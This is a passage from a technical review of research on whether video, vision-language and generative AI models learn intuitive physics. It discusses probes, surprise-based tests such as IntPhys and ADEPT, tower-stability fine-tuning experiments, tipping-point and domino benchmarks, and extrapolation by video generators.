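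But the lack of overlap doesn't prove this. A physics engine also stores its answer separately from the velocities used to calculate it. An encoder could likewise use direction in one layer and store its answer in unrelated features. The videos of rolling balls also contain no collisions, so they don't show how the encoders represent contact, the event that matters in Physion.

### Information that is present and information that is used

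How much information a probe finds depends on the probe. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* compares probes on the test with paired videos, where random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Using features from the same V-JEPA 2 encoder, a simple weighted sum succeeded on 47.9% of pairs, a probe with extra layers on 86.3%, and one that could compare moments in time on 94.4%. A strong probe may find information that a weak one misses, but it may also do some of the physical reasoning itself. Li and colleagues trained strong probes.

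Li and colleagues also left out the part of V-JEPA 2 that makes predictions, because their probe reads only the trained encoder's features. They accept that the network could contain something like forward simulation that their test did not use. The encoder's features can support prediction, as Assran and colleagues showed by training a new predictor on them with less than 62 hours of robot video. It predicts the features of the next frame from the robot's planned movement. Robot arms using this predictor picked up and placed objects in laboratories that had supplied none of the training data.

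Changing the information inside the network is a more direct way to find out whether the network uses it. Joseph and colleagues did this for the rolling ball. When they altered the features along a single probe's axis, the direction they then read out was still more than 80° from the intended one. When they altered the features along dozens of axes together, the error fell below half a degree. But they checked the result only by reading the direction out again, and did not test whether the change affected any of the network's answers that depend on direction.

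The same intervention on a Physion clip could reveal more by testing whether a contact probe relies on a ball's encoded direction. If researchers changed that direction so that the ball would miss the yellow object, a probe that relied on it should change its output from "yes" to "no". If the output stayed the same, the probe must have relied on something else, even if another probe could decode the ball's direction accurately.

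## Surprise at impossible events

Li and colleagues had to train a probe before they could compare V-JEPA 2 with people on Physion. Violation-of-expectation tests, which psychologists developed for infants who can't answer questions, don't need a probe. An infant sees two nearly identical events, one of them impossible. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen, and when the screen drops, the ball is either there or gone. If infants look longer when the ball is gone, psychologists infer that they expected to see it.

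Researchers can run the same test on any model that predicts the next part of a video. They show the model both versions and check which one departs further from the model's predictions.

### Calculating surprise

If a model gives probabilities, its surprise is the same negative logarithm that often serves as a training penalty:

surprise = −ln(probability of the new frame, given the earlier frames)

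Suppose a model gives a 98% chance that the ball will be behind the screen and a 2% chance that it won't. Its surprise is 0.02 if the ball is there and 3.91 if the ball is gone.

Many networks predict features instead of probabilities. For these, researchers use the prediction error:

surprise = sum of |predicted feature − observed feature|

If the network predicts the features 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, and the frame with the ball has 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4, the surprise is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2. If the frame without the ball has 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4, the surprise is 0.7 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.5.

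Real differences are much smaller. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. On videos about vanishing objects, its average surprise was only about 0.008 higher for the impossible version, while the standard deviation between videos of the same type was 0.012 to 0.016. Comparing two versions of one scene removes most of that variation, but the margin is so small that any other difference between the versions could determine which one gets the higher surprise score.

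Test designers try to prevent this by making videos in sets of four. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a ball rolling down a path. In the two possible videos, the ball either hits a brick and changes course or rolls straight on with no brick in the way. The impossible videos swap the endings, so that the ball passes straight through the brick or swerves without one. A model therefore can't tell whether a video is possible from the brick or the ball's path alone.

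### ADEPT

Smith, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations*, built a simulation model for this test. Their model, ADEPT, processes a video one frame at a time:

1. One network outlines the objects in the frame. Another estimates each object's size, position, rotation and velocity, using this frame and two earlier ones. It describes every object as either a thin slab, such as a screen, or an ellipsoid.
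2. ADEPT keeps a set of complete guesses about the scene, called particles, which include objects that are out of sight. A physics engine moves each particle forward, with some randomness.
3. ADEPT compares each particle with the objects found in the next frame. The weighted average of the probabilities that the particles give to those objects determines the surprise.
4. Particles that match the frame well gain weight. ADEPT copies the heavy ones and drops the light ones.

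An ordinary physics engine would never make an object vanish, so after an impossible event no particle would match the video. Smith and colleagues therefore let the engine very occasionally add an object, remove one or change its velocity without a physical cause.

For example, suppose the ball is behind the screen in 98 of 100 equally weighted particles and has vanished in the other two. The screen drops and nothing is there. If a particle with the ball gives this view a probability of 0.01, and a particle without it gives 0.9, the total is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.028, and the surprise is about 3.6. The two particles without the ball now carry about 65% of the weight, which is the probability ADEPT now assigns to the ball being gone.

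The networks in step 1 learned from 1,000 videos of objects moving without collisions. The test had 1,512 videos of eight kinds of event, all with objects that were not in the training videos. Accuracy is the share of video pairs in which the impossible video caused more surprise than the possible one. Smith and colleagues compared ADEPT with three deep networks that predicted the video directly. The last column gives the accuracy of the best of these three networks on each kind of event.

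| Impossible event | ADEPT | Best network |
|---|---|---|
| Object appears from nowhere behind a screen | 77% | 63% |
| Object vanishes behind a screen | 83% | 52% |
| Screen rotates through an object | 79% | 81% |
| Same, then the screen swings back to reveal the object | 73% | 84% |
| Object gets from one screen to another without crossing the gap | 79% | 77% |
| Object crosses the gap in view, but two objects turn out to be there | 80% | 82% |
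| Object crosses a hidden area too fast | 76% | 60% |
| Object ends up on the far side of a solid wall | 68% | 52% |

ADEPT averaged 79%, and the three networks averaged 63%, 57% and 47%. ADEPT did well with unfamiliar shapes, scoring 85% with toys and 84% with simple solids such as cones, but only 68% with objects from everyday categories that were new to it. It treats almost every object as an ellipsoid, which helps because new shapes then look much like old ones. For the same reason, it would miss a truck that turned into a boot of the same size.

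As in the 2024 comparison by Wang and colleagues, the simulation had its physics built in. The networks had to learn from videos that showed no collisions, so they had little chance to learn that a wall stops a ball.

Smith and colleagues also asked 60 people to rate how surprising they found 64 of the videos. ADEPT's accuracy was close to people's for six of the eight events, and its overall distance from human accuracy was less than half that of any network. The comparison uses one accuracy score per event, so it doesn't show whether ADEPT and people misjudged the same videos.

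ADEPT's responses differed most from people's on videos involving walls and videos in which objects appear from nowhere. In one of the wall videos, its networks correctly located the object on the far side of the wall, but its particles still had it on the near side. ADEPT simulated the scene at every step but still failed the test, because it used only the distance between the two positions, ignored the wall between them, and so treated the mismatch as a small measurement error.

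### Learned vision, learned physics

ADEPT is a hybrid in which networks learn to find the objects and a hand-built engine predicts their motion. Wu, Yildirim and colleagues published an earlier hybrid, Galileo, in 2015. Given a video of objects sliding down a ramp and hitting other objects, it tried different masses, shapes and amounts of friction in a physics engine until the simulated motion resembled the video. The researchers then trained a network on these estimates to predict the properties directly from an image, which gave the search a better starting point. Such hybrids learn how things look, which is hard to write down, and keep the laws of motion that engineers already know.

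PLATO, which Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues introduced in 2022, also learns the motion. It encodes each object separately, and a network trained on videos of possible events predicts how the objects' codes will change. Its surprise is the prediction error. Similar networks without separate object codes did much worse. PLATO also showed the expected surprise on ADEPT's videos, which contain new shapes, without further training. But as Bordes and colleagues note, it relies on segmentation masks, which mark each object's pixels, to find the objects.

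### V-JEPA without built-in objects

V-JEPA has neither a physics engine nor object masks. It learned from ordinary internet videos in the same way as V-JEPA 2. Garrido and colleagues measured its surprise on three tests. It picked out the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a 2018 set of simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66% on GRASP, another simulated set, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses videos of real objects. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did little better than untrained networks.

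The researchers concluded that a network can learn intuitive physics without built-in knowledge of objects. This bears on an old debate in psychology about whether infants are born with such knowledge.

V-JEPA did better on some physical principles than on others. The table shows how accurate a slightly smaller version was on the parts of GRASP where it clearly beat untrained networks.

| Principle | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
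|---|---|---|
| Unsupported objects fall off a platform | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Objects fall when dropped | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Objects don't appear or vanish | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| Objects move along continuous paths | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| Objects don't change their motion by themselves | 62.0% | 54.3% |

V-JEPA showed no significant gain on collisions, solidity (objects can't pass through each other) or colour changes. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions are rare in the training videos and that V-JEPA processes too few frames per second to follow them. This weakness matters for the comparison with simulation because most of a physics engine's computation deals with contact between objects.

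V-JEPA's failures on solidity and gravity in InfLevel are weaker evidence about its grasp of physics. Understanding those videos requires having seen an earlier clip that introduces the objects, and V-JEPA's memory covers only three or four seconds.

### A flaw in IntPhys

In November 2026 Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues showed in *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* that a program with no knowledge of objects could score 99.8% on IntPhys. The impossible videos in IntPhys join the start of one rendered video to the end of another. Each rendering has its own faint noise, so the background changes at the join by one or two brightness levels out of 255, too little for people to notice. The program finds the first frame at which the two versions of a video differ and picks the one whose background changes more as the impossible one.

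The sets of four balanced the events shown in the videos, but every impossible video still contained a join and no possible one did. Garrido and colleagues had also checked for simple visual cues by testing untrained networks, which scored about 51%. That check probably missed the flaw because a network must learn to predict a steady background before a tiny change in it stands out.

Villar-Corrales and colleagues repaired the videos by copying background pixels from the possible version into the impossible one, then tested several models on both sets. Their own network, AVJ-WM, predicts features of video and sound.

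| Model | Original IntPhys | Repaired IntPhys |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, large | 70.3% | 58.4% |
| V-JEPA 2, huge | 87.3% | 69.4% |
| V-JEPA 2, giant | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 92.4% | 64.6% |
| AVJ-WM | 99.4% | 70.8% |

They did not retest the original V-JEPA, so nobody knows how much of its 98% score came from the flaw, but its successors' results suggest that much of it did. The same doubt applies to other findings from the original videos, such as V-JEPA matching or beating people on every principle in IntPhys and reaching over 70% accuracy with only 128 hours of training video.

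The evidence still supports a weaker version of the 2025 claim. Networks without a built-in notion of objects seem to learn some expectations about them, but far less reliably than one would infer from a score of 98%. With 6,480 pairs, guessing would almost always score within about a point of 50%, so all five models still detect something in the repaired videos. V-JEPA's results on GRASP and InfLevel don't depend on IntPhys.

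### IntPhys 2

Scores on IntPhys were so high that Bordes and colleagues had made a harder test, IntPhys 2, before anyone reported the flaw. It has 1,416 realistic videos, including a main set of 253 scenes with four videos each. The impossible event always involves something out of view, because an object hides it or the camera turns away. The videos test whether a model expects objects to persist, keep their form, follow continuous paths and stay solid.

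| Judge | Main set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| People, majority of three | 96.4% | 92.4% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| V-JEPA | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 53.2% |

The human figure is for a majority vote of three people. If their errors were independent, an average person would be right about 89% of the time. If their errors overlapped, as is likely, an average person's accuracy would be between 89% and 96%. People also had the harder task, because they judged each video by itself, while V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 only had to rank the two videos in a pair.

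V-JEPA 2 may not have done better than chance. Guessing on the main set's 506 pairs would give a score between about 46% and 54% in 95% of cases. V-JEPA 2's 57.5% is above that range, but Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. Villar-Corrales and colleagues chose the settings on separate videos and got 53.8% for the same model.

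Probes trained on labelled videos extract somewhat more information. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), probes on several frozen networks, including a larger V-JEPA 2, scored roughly 55% to 68%, depending on the principle tested.

General-purpose multimodal models have improved much more. Villar-Corrales and colleagues cite 2026 scores of 77.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 74.6% for Gemini 4 Argon. These scores come from a dashboard run by the Center for AI Safety, which tests the models itself, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. The models judged single videos, as people did. They answer in text, so their scores don't measure surprise, and they could have reached their answers by reasoning about the scene in words.

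### Learning from a child's view

Infants acquire these expectations from far less visual experience than V-JEPA 2 needed, so the kind of video a network is trained on might matter more than the amount. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA network on 472 hours of video from head cameras that three children wore between 6 and 32 months of age. They then tested it on IntPhys 2 alongside three other networks.

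| Network | Training video | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours, children's cameras | 50% |
| VideoMAE | 472 hours, children's cameras | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours, online tutorials | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | over 1.7 million hours, mostly online | 52% |

Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough, and that models may also need data about an agent's own movements. But because every network scored near chance on IntPhys 2, the test can't show which training data are better. One network could have learned much more than another about objects in plain view without the test detecting it.

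The cameras also captured an average of only 157 hours per child, less than 2% of the roughly 9,500 hours that a child is awake between those ages, assuming 12 waking hours a day. Su and colleagues acknowledge that a larger set of such recordings might give better results.

*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) reports more encouraging results for learning from everyday video. In a few examples, its model, BabyZWM, predicted that a heavy object would push a lighter one aside when moved into it. V-JEPA handles this kind of interaction badly. The paper calls the BabyZWM result preliminary because it comes from a small sample and a single training run.

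### Detecting a violation without predicting it

The highest score on IntPhys 2 comes from a method that was not designed to model physics. In *GEOPHYS*, Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) used image encoders that had never been trained on video. An encoder's features for successive frames trace a path over the course of a video. The researchers measured how uneven this path was, for instance how sharply it turned or how much its steps varied in length, and labelled the video with the more uneven path in each pair impossible. By combining several encoders, they identified 93.3% of the impossible videos.

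They do not claim that the encoders represent physics. It is unclear why the method works so well, because an object that changes while out of sight shouldn't cause a jump between frames. The possible and impossible videos may differ in some other way, as they did in IntPhys, and it would be worth checking IntPhys 2 for similar differences.

Internò and colleagues also compared one encoder with recordings of electrical activity in people's brains. In one impossible event, a single object went behind a screen and two came out. Both the brain signal and the unevenness of the encoder's path rose when the second object appeared. In the opposite event, two objects went in and one came out, and both measures were lower than in the possible version. Both measures therefore seem to follow the number of objects rather than how impossible the event is.

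While the objects were hidden, the brain signal stayed high, as it would if people kept the objects in mind, but the encoder's signal fell almost to zero. A test that checks only whether the impossible video was identified would miss this difference. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* also warns that scores on such tests don't fully separate sensitivity to physics from a general ability to follow change over time.

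Even a flawless test of this kind would provide limited evidence of simulation. A model can detect that a ball has vanished if it stores only the fact that there was a ball, without computing where it should be by now. Varying the size of the violation would reveal more. If a ball rolls behind a screen at a steady speed, a simulator predicts when it will emerge, so its surprise should grow the earlier or later the ball emerges relative to that moment. If the ball enters twice as fast, the predicted moment should come correspondingly sooner. A model that stores only the ball's existence would show about the same surprise no matter when the ball emerged.

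## Vision-language models that judge and build towers

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so researchers can show it a tower and ask it the same question they ask people. A group at Helmholtz Munich did this in three studies. The first tested models as released, the second trained models on towers, and the third had models learn to build towers by trial and error.

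### Untuned models on photographs

In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2025) showed five models 100 of Lerer and colleagues' photographs of wooden towers. Only GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus were good at naming the blocks' colours from top to bottom, and only GPT-4V judged stability significantly better than chance. Its odds of answering "stable" were 2.6 times as high for a stable tower as for an unstable one. If half of the photographs showed stable towers, its accuracy was at most about 62%.

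The 107 people who judged the same photographs averaged 65.6% correct. With 100 photographs, GPT-4V's accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points, so it may have been as accurate as people, but it made different mistakes. Its answers explained 6.6% of the variance in individual people's answers, and the average human answer explained 35.4%. Few models could predict individuals better than the average human answer does, so GPT-4V captured roughly a fifth of the predictable variance.

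The models also saw pictures of stacks of 6 to 19 blocks and estimated how many would fall if one were removed. GPT-4V came close to human accuracy, but even the model that counted the blocks best was off by more than one on average. When Schulze Buschoff and colleagues asked the models to rate from 0 to 100 how responsible a particular block was for holding up the others, Claude 3 Opus always answered 100. These models are now several generations old.

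### Fine-tuning on towers and pyramids

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a narrower task. In *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models* (2025), Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of the openly available model Qwen2-VL, with 2 billion and 7 billion weights. Each training set had 10,000 computer-generated pictures with correct answers.

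To save memory, the researchers left the original weights fixed and trained small adapters. Each adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, one with 16 columns and the other with 16 rows, to a layer's weight matrix. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while its adapter has 131,072, less than 1% as many.

Some pictures showed a tower of 2 to 7 blocks, and the model had to say whether it would fall. Others showed a pyramid of 3 to 15 blocks, one of them red, and the model had to say whether any other block would fall if the red one were not there.

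Before fine-tuning, the models answered at about chance. After training on towers of two to four blocks, they judged between 68% and 83% of towers that size correctly, depending on the number of blocks. They did worse on towers of five to seven blocks but still beat the untuned models. People's accuracy also fell with height, from 71% for three blocks to 56% for seven. The 7-billion-weight model judged tall towers no better after training on them than after training only on short ones. An unfamiliar number of blocks was therefore a much smaller problem than it had been for the networks of 2016.

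Moving from rendered images to photographs was a bigger change. The 7-billion-weight model trained on rendered towers of two to four blocks beat chance only on photographs that showed four blocks. Training on towers also didn't help with pyramids, or vice versa. A model trained on a mixture of the two did well on both and improved somewhat on photographs, so the model was large enough to learn both tasks.

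The failure on pyramids may come partly from answering the wrong question. Every pyramid stands as drawn, so a model that ignored the red block and kept answering the question from its training, whether the blocks will fall, would say "no" to nearly every picture. Its accuracy would be near chance even if it judged stability perfectly.

### Training on human answers

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues also collected one human answer for each of the same 10,000 towers of two to four blocks, from about 100 people in total. These answers matched the true outcome for 63.5% of the towers. The researchers fine-tuned another copy of the 7-billion-weight model on these answers and used Cohen's kappa to measure its agreement with a separate group of people.

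| Training data | Kappa on rendered towers | Kappa on photographs | Kappa on pyramids |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcomes | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Human answers | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.01 |

The researchers give the kappa formula for right/wrong scores, but they apparently calculated kappa from the yes/no answers, because they report high values for agreement with the true outcomes. The values therefore partly reflect accuracy.

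People were right about 67% of towers with two to four blocks. If the model trained on true outcomes was right about 76%, and its errors were independent of people's, the two would agree on 59% of towers, for a kappa of about 0.18. The reported kappa of 0.17 is therefore no evidence of shared mistakes. The kappa of 0.35 for the model trained on human answers is evidence of shared mistakes, because that model was slightly less accurate and accuracy alone would give it a lower kappa than the model trained on true outcomes.

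The similarity carried over to photographs, where the model trained on human answers was also more accurate than the one trained on true outcomes. This is surprising because the human answers contained so many errors. Part of the explanation is that random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of examples, which leaves the mistakes that people make consistently. It is less clear why the human answers transferred better, but they may have made the model rely less on fine details of the rendered images that people don't notice.

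This model probably had little chance to learn the human lean towards "falls". The human answers matched the true outcomes 63.5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.27. Since half of the towers stood, these figures imply that people answered "falls" roughly 40% to 60% of the time, compared with 77% in the 2016 experiments. People in this study earned a small bonus for each correct answer, which may have reduced the lean. The experiment shows that a model can learn some of people's errors from their answers, but not whether it would learn the illusion about balanced towers.

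On pyramids, the model's agreement with people fell to chance (kappa −0.01). A model that gives the same answer to every picture would also have a kappa of 0, so the result could reflect either a failure of reasoning or a tendency to answer "no".

### Learning to build by trial and error

Many psychologists think that children learn physics by acting on objects and seeing what happens, not just by watching. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's knowledge would generalise better if it learned by trial and error rather than from worked examples. The main model was Qwen3-VL with 8 billion weights, again fine-tuned through adapters.

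They made two sets of pictures. In the first, a tower of two to four cubes is perfectly aligned except for the top cube, which is off to one side. In the second, the loose cube lies on the floor beside the tower. The model had to do one of the following:

- judge whether a tower with a displaced top cube is stable
- give a whole number that moves the top cube sideways to the most stable position
- give a whole number that moves the cube on the floor sideways to the centre
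- give two numbers that move the cube on the floor sideways and up onto the tower

In supervised fine-tuning, the program shows the model the correct answer and adjusts the adapters to make that answer more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model never sees the correct answer. It produces 16 answers to each picture, and the program gives each one a reward. For judgments the reward is 1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong and −1 if the program can't read it. For moves it depends on the distance d between the cube's final position and the best one:

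reward if the tower stands = 20 × exp(−d²)

reward if it does not = 2 × exp(−d²) − 2

A move that leaves a standing tower with d = 0.3 earns 18.3, while a move that fails with d = 1 earns −1.3. The program then compares each reward with the other 15:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 12 of 16 judgments are right, the average is 0.75, so each right answer has an advantage of about 0.6 and each wrong one about −1.7. The program makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

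The table gives the scores after 10,000 training steps, with reinforcement learning first and supervised fine-tuning second. The maximum score is 1 for judging and 20 for moving.

| Trained to | Judge stability | Move top cube | Move floor cube sideways | Move floor cube sideways and up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge stability | 0.943 / 0.969 | 10.6 / 12.2 | −0.4 / −0.4 | −0.7 / −0.8 |
| Move top cube | 0.788 / 0.624 | 20.0 / 20.0 | −0.2 / −0.3 | −0.5 / −0.6 |
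| Move floor cube sideways | 0.503 / 0.596 | 0.0 / −0.1 | 20.0 / 20.0 | 3.7 / −5.0 |
| Move floor cube sideways and up | −0.264 / 0.506 | 0.8 / −0.2 | 5.4 / 19.3 | 17.3 / 19.9 |

(The paper's running text gives 0.624 where the table has 0.788, but that repeats the supervised score. Both of the paper's tables have 0.788.)

Both methods produced models that did the task they were trained on almost perfectly, but neither produced a model that could do all four tasks. Trial and error had no consistent advantage. Its best result was in the transfer from moving the top cube to judging stability (0.788 against 0.624), but the same model could already judge stability better than chance before any fine-tuning. In a 32-billion-weight version of the model, only supervised fine-tuning produced that transfer.

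Some of the scores are low because answers were in the wrong form. The model that learned by trial and error to give two numbers scored −0.264 on stability because 5,770 of its 10,000 answers were neither "yes" nor "no". Of the rest, 74% were correct. The scores of 10.6 and 12.2, by contrast, overstate ability, because an answer of 0 leaves the top cube where it is and so earns a good reward whenever the tower already stands.

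Neither explanation accounts for the clearest failure. In both the top-cube and floor-cube tasks, the model must give a single number that moves the cube sideways to the centre. The correct answers differ only because the floor cube starts further away. Yet models trained on one task scored about 0 on the other, so they had not learned a general relation between the distance in the picture and the number to give.

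On 100 photographs of real towers, the models trained to judge stability were right 60% of the time after reinforcement learning and 59% after supervised fine-tuning. The average person judged about 66% correctly. With so few photographs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

The training towers may explain part of this. If only the top cube is out of line, the tower stands whenever that cube would balance on the one beneath it. The offset between neighbouring blocks, the cue that misled the network in Fuchs and colleagues' study, is then always enough to give the right answer. Real towers can have several offsets that add up, and a model would not learn to combine them from the training pictures.

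### Information that the models don't use

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues trained simple probes on the features in each layer of the model. Even before fine-tuning, the probes could predict both a tower's stability and the offset of its top cube with high accuracy, and fine-tuning barely changed this. The untuned model's own answers about stability were much less accurate than the probes' predictions.

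The researchers note that this information was easy to find because the camera never moved and the lower cubes were always aligned. A few pixels along one line of the image were enough to determine stability. The probes therefore show that the offset reaches the model's inner layers, but not that the model represents stability in general.

Further tests revealed some useful learning that did not show up in the transfer scores. An older 7-billion-weight model trained to move the top cube showed no transfer to judging stability. But after only 100 steps of supervised training on judging, it was more accurate than a model without the earlier training. Its accuracy reached between 78% and 84% if the earlier training on moves had been supervised, and between 59% and 75% if it had used reinforcement learning, depending on how long that training had lasted. Longer reinforcement training tended to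 lower the score.

Reinforcement learning did have an advantage when a model learned two tasks one after the other, because it preserved the first skill, while supervised fine-tuning quickly erased it. Mixing the two tasks during training also prevented this loss.

These experiments tested a narrow kind of interaction, in which the model proposed one move, received a number and never saw a tower collapse. In a later version it saw three pictures linked by two moves that the program had chosen. The models had 7 to 32 billion weights, and the researchers trained adapters on compressed versions of them. Larger models that explore freely might learn more. *ICPRL* (2026) describes a step in that direction. It trains a vision-language model on histories of attempts and their consequences so that the model can adapt to a new physical puzzle without further changes to its weights. A separately trained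 network predicts outcomes and guides the model's exploration.

### The strongest models in late 2026

Current commercial models are far better at physical judgment than the ones in these studies, but without tools they are still unreliable near a tipping point. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, using photographs and edited images in pairs that look almost the same but have different outcomes, such as a cup slightly more or less than halfway over the edge of a table. Gemini predicted both outcomes correctly for 87.3% of 150 pairs, compared with about 25% expected from guessing.

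They also made 480 simulated pictures of boxes at the edge of a desk, blocks on a slope, seesaws and stacks of three blocks. In each scene they varied one quantity in small steps through the tipping point. Gemini was right on 74.2% of the pictures. Its accuracy was 38% immediately next to the tipping point and did not pass 90% until eleven steps away.

On the stacks, Gemini erred in the opposite direction to people. It called 25 collapsing stacks stable and never called a stable stack unstable. It may have relied on the cue that compares only neighbouring blocks. If three blocks are stacked with each offset in the same direction from the one below, the stack falls once the offset exceeds a third of a block's width, but each block would balance on the one beneath it until the offset reached half a width. Relying on the cue would therefore mean calling every stack between those limits stable.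 Luo and colleagues used both stacks like this and zigzag stacks, for which the cue gives the right answer, so checking which stacks produced the errors would test this explanation.

Longer chains of events are harder for models to predict. *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tested 30 models on drawings in which a pushed ball sets off a sequence of ramps, pendulums, seesaws and dominoes. The models must predict which of several people the moving objects will hit. Each drawing is paired with another that differs by one to three grid steps in a single quantity, such as the width of a seesaw's counterweight, and that difference changes whether one of the people is hit.

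The table gives results for 124 of the drawings. A model that gives the same answer for both twins scores 50% on the person whose fate changes. The "both twins" columns count a pair as correct only if the model gets every person's fate right in both drawings.

| Model | That person, unaided | That person, with calculation | Both twins, unaided | Both twins, with calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
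| GPT-6.1-Sol | 72% | 82% | 34% | 42% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71% | 92% | 34% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70% | 83% | 34% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69% | 85% | 24% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 91% | 13% | 50% |

On the full set of 854 drawings, GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reached 75% on that person without help. For the "with calculation" columns, the prompt set out the calculation for the deciding step and supplied the quantities it needs, including speeds that a still picture can't show. Pointing to the deciding step without the calculation helped much less. Three Claude models also received the scenes as text with exact coordinates, and their accuracy without help changed by at most 6 points, so poor vision wasn't the main problem, at least for them.

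Neither study tested GPT-6.2 Astra, and Ferrara did not test people. The results therefore show where these models fail but not whether people would do better or make the same mistakes.

### Models that measure and simulate

A model that can write code can combine the two approaches to prediction by measuring a picture and running a physics engine. Luo and colleagues tested this by giving Gemini 4 Argon two sets of tools. With the first, it wrote programs to measure the image and then reasoned from the measurements. With the second, it also had to rebuild the scene in the physics engine MuJoCo and answer with the simulated outcome.

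| Method | Pairs of real scenes | Pictures near a tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 87.3% | 74.2% |
| Measurement | 93.3% | over 99% |
| Measurement and simulation | over 91% | 98% |

Measurement removed all the errors on stacks, boxes and slopes. It took about ten minutes per picture, while the direct answer took a single reply, so some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning. But the errors in the direct answers were concentrated in cases where small distances matter most, which is where measurement should help.

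The simulation barely improved Gemini's predictions. Gemini had to record a prediction before it ran the physics engine, and it changed that prediction after the simulation in only 4 of 761 cases, three times for the better and once for the worse. Most of the remaining errors occurred because Gemini rebuilt the scene wrongly. In one case, it reconstructed a stack of books as standing by itself when the stack was leaning on a prop.

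These scenes require little simulation, because most depend on one quantity and a simple rule. A model can tell whether a box at the edge of a desk will fall by checking whether its centre of mass is past the edge. Davis and Marcus had argued that people, too, don't need to simulate when a rule gives the answer. In DominoBench, by contrast, the ball's speed at each step depends on everything before it. A simulator would supply the quantities that Ferrara's models lacked, but the test did not let models run code.

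Other researchers have combined language models with simulators. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) describes earlier work that ran a simulation and gave a language model the outcome before the model answered. Its own method learns programs that pick out meaningful events from a simulation's long record of positions, so the language model can reason about those events. In *Code World Model* (2026), a language model writes and revises the code that updates a scene, and a video model draws the result.

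A simulator used only during training can also help a model. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026) used one to generate mechanics problems and trained language models on them. Their scores on mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad rose by up to 7 percentage points, although the training included no real exam questions. Training on simulated physics can therefore transfer to new problems, unlike the training on towers. But these were written problems, so the models didn't have to extract distances from a picture. Scores on mathematics tests rose too, so some of the improvement was probably in calculation.

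The version of Gemini that used MuJoCo worked much like Zhang and colleagues' 2016 program, except that it reported the result of a single simulation without added noise. There was therefore no reason to expect it to share the human illusion about balanced towers. Researchers could add the 2016 program's noise to Gemini's reconstructions and test whether its errors then match people's, both on towers and on the many other scenes it can reconstruct.

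## Video generators asked to predict unfamiliar motion

A model that only answers "falls" or "stands" will be right half the time by guessing, but it is much harder to guess an object's whole path. Video generators have to predict that path, because they take one or more opening frames, often with a line of text, and draw the frames that follow. Most are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps until a video remains.

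OpenAI promoted its generator Sora with the idea that larger video models could become general simulators of the physical world. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on scenes simple enough to measure exactly.

### Balls inside and outside the training range

Kang and colleagues used a two-dimensional simulator with a frame 10 units wide to make videos of three kinds of motion: a ball moving horizontally at a steady speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball flying sideways while gravity pulled it down. They trained diffusion networks with between 22 million and 310 million weights from scratch on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos of one kind. Each network then received the first three frames of a new video, which are enough to work out the speed, and generated the other 29.

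In the training videos, the balls had radii of 0.7 to 1.5 units and speeds of 1.0 to 4.0 units per second. The out-of-distribution tests used radii of 0.3 to 0.6 or 1.5 to 2.0, speeds of 0 to 0.8 or 4.5 to 6.0, or both. A program located the balls in the drawn frames and calculated:

error = average of |drawn speed − true speed|

*Programmatic Video Prediction Using Large Language Models* (2025) lists the errors for steady motion and collisions.

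| Network and training videos | Steady motion, inside range | Steady motion, outside | Collisions, inside range | Collisions, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 30,000 | 0.022 | 0.435 | 0.027 | 0.187 |
| Small, 3 million | 0.015 | 0.288 | 0.023 | 0.153 |
| Large, 30,000 | 0.015 | 0.378 | 0.024 | 0.270 |
| Large, 3 million | 0.012 | 0.427 | 0.015 | 0.161 |

For steady motion, even the true video has an error of about 0.010, because the program can't locate a ball perfectly from pixels. The large network was therefore almost perfect inside the range. Outside it, errors were between 7 and 34 times as large.

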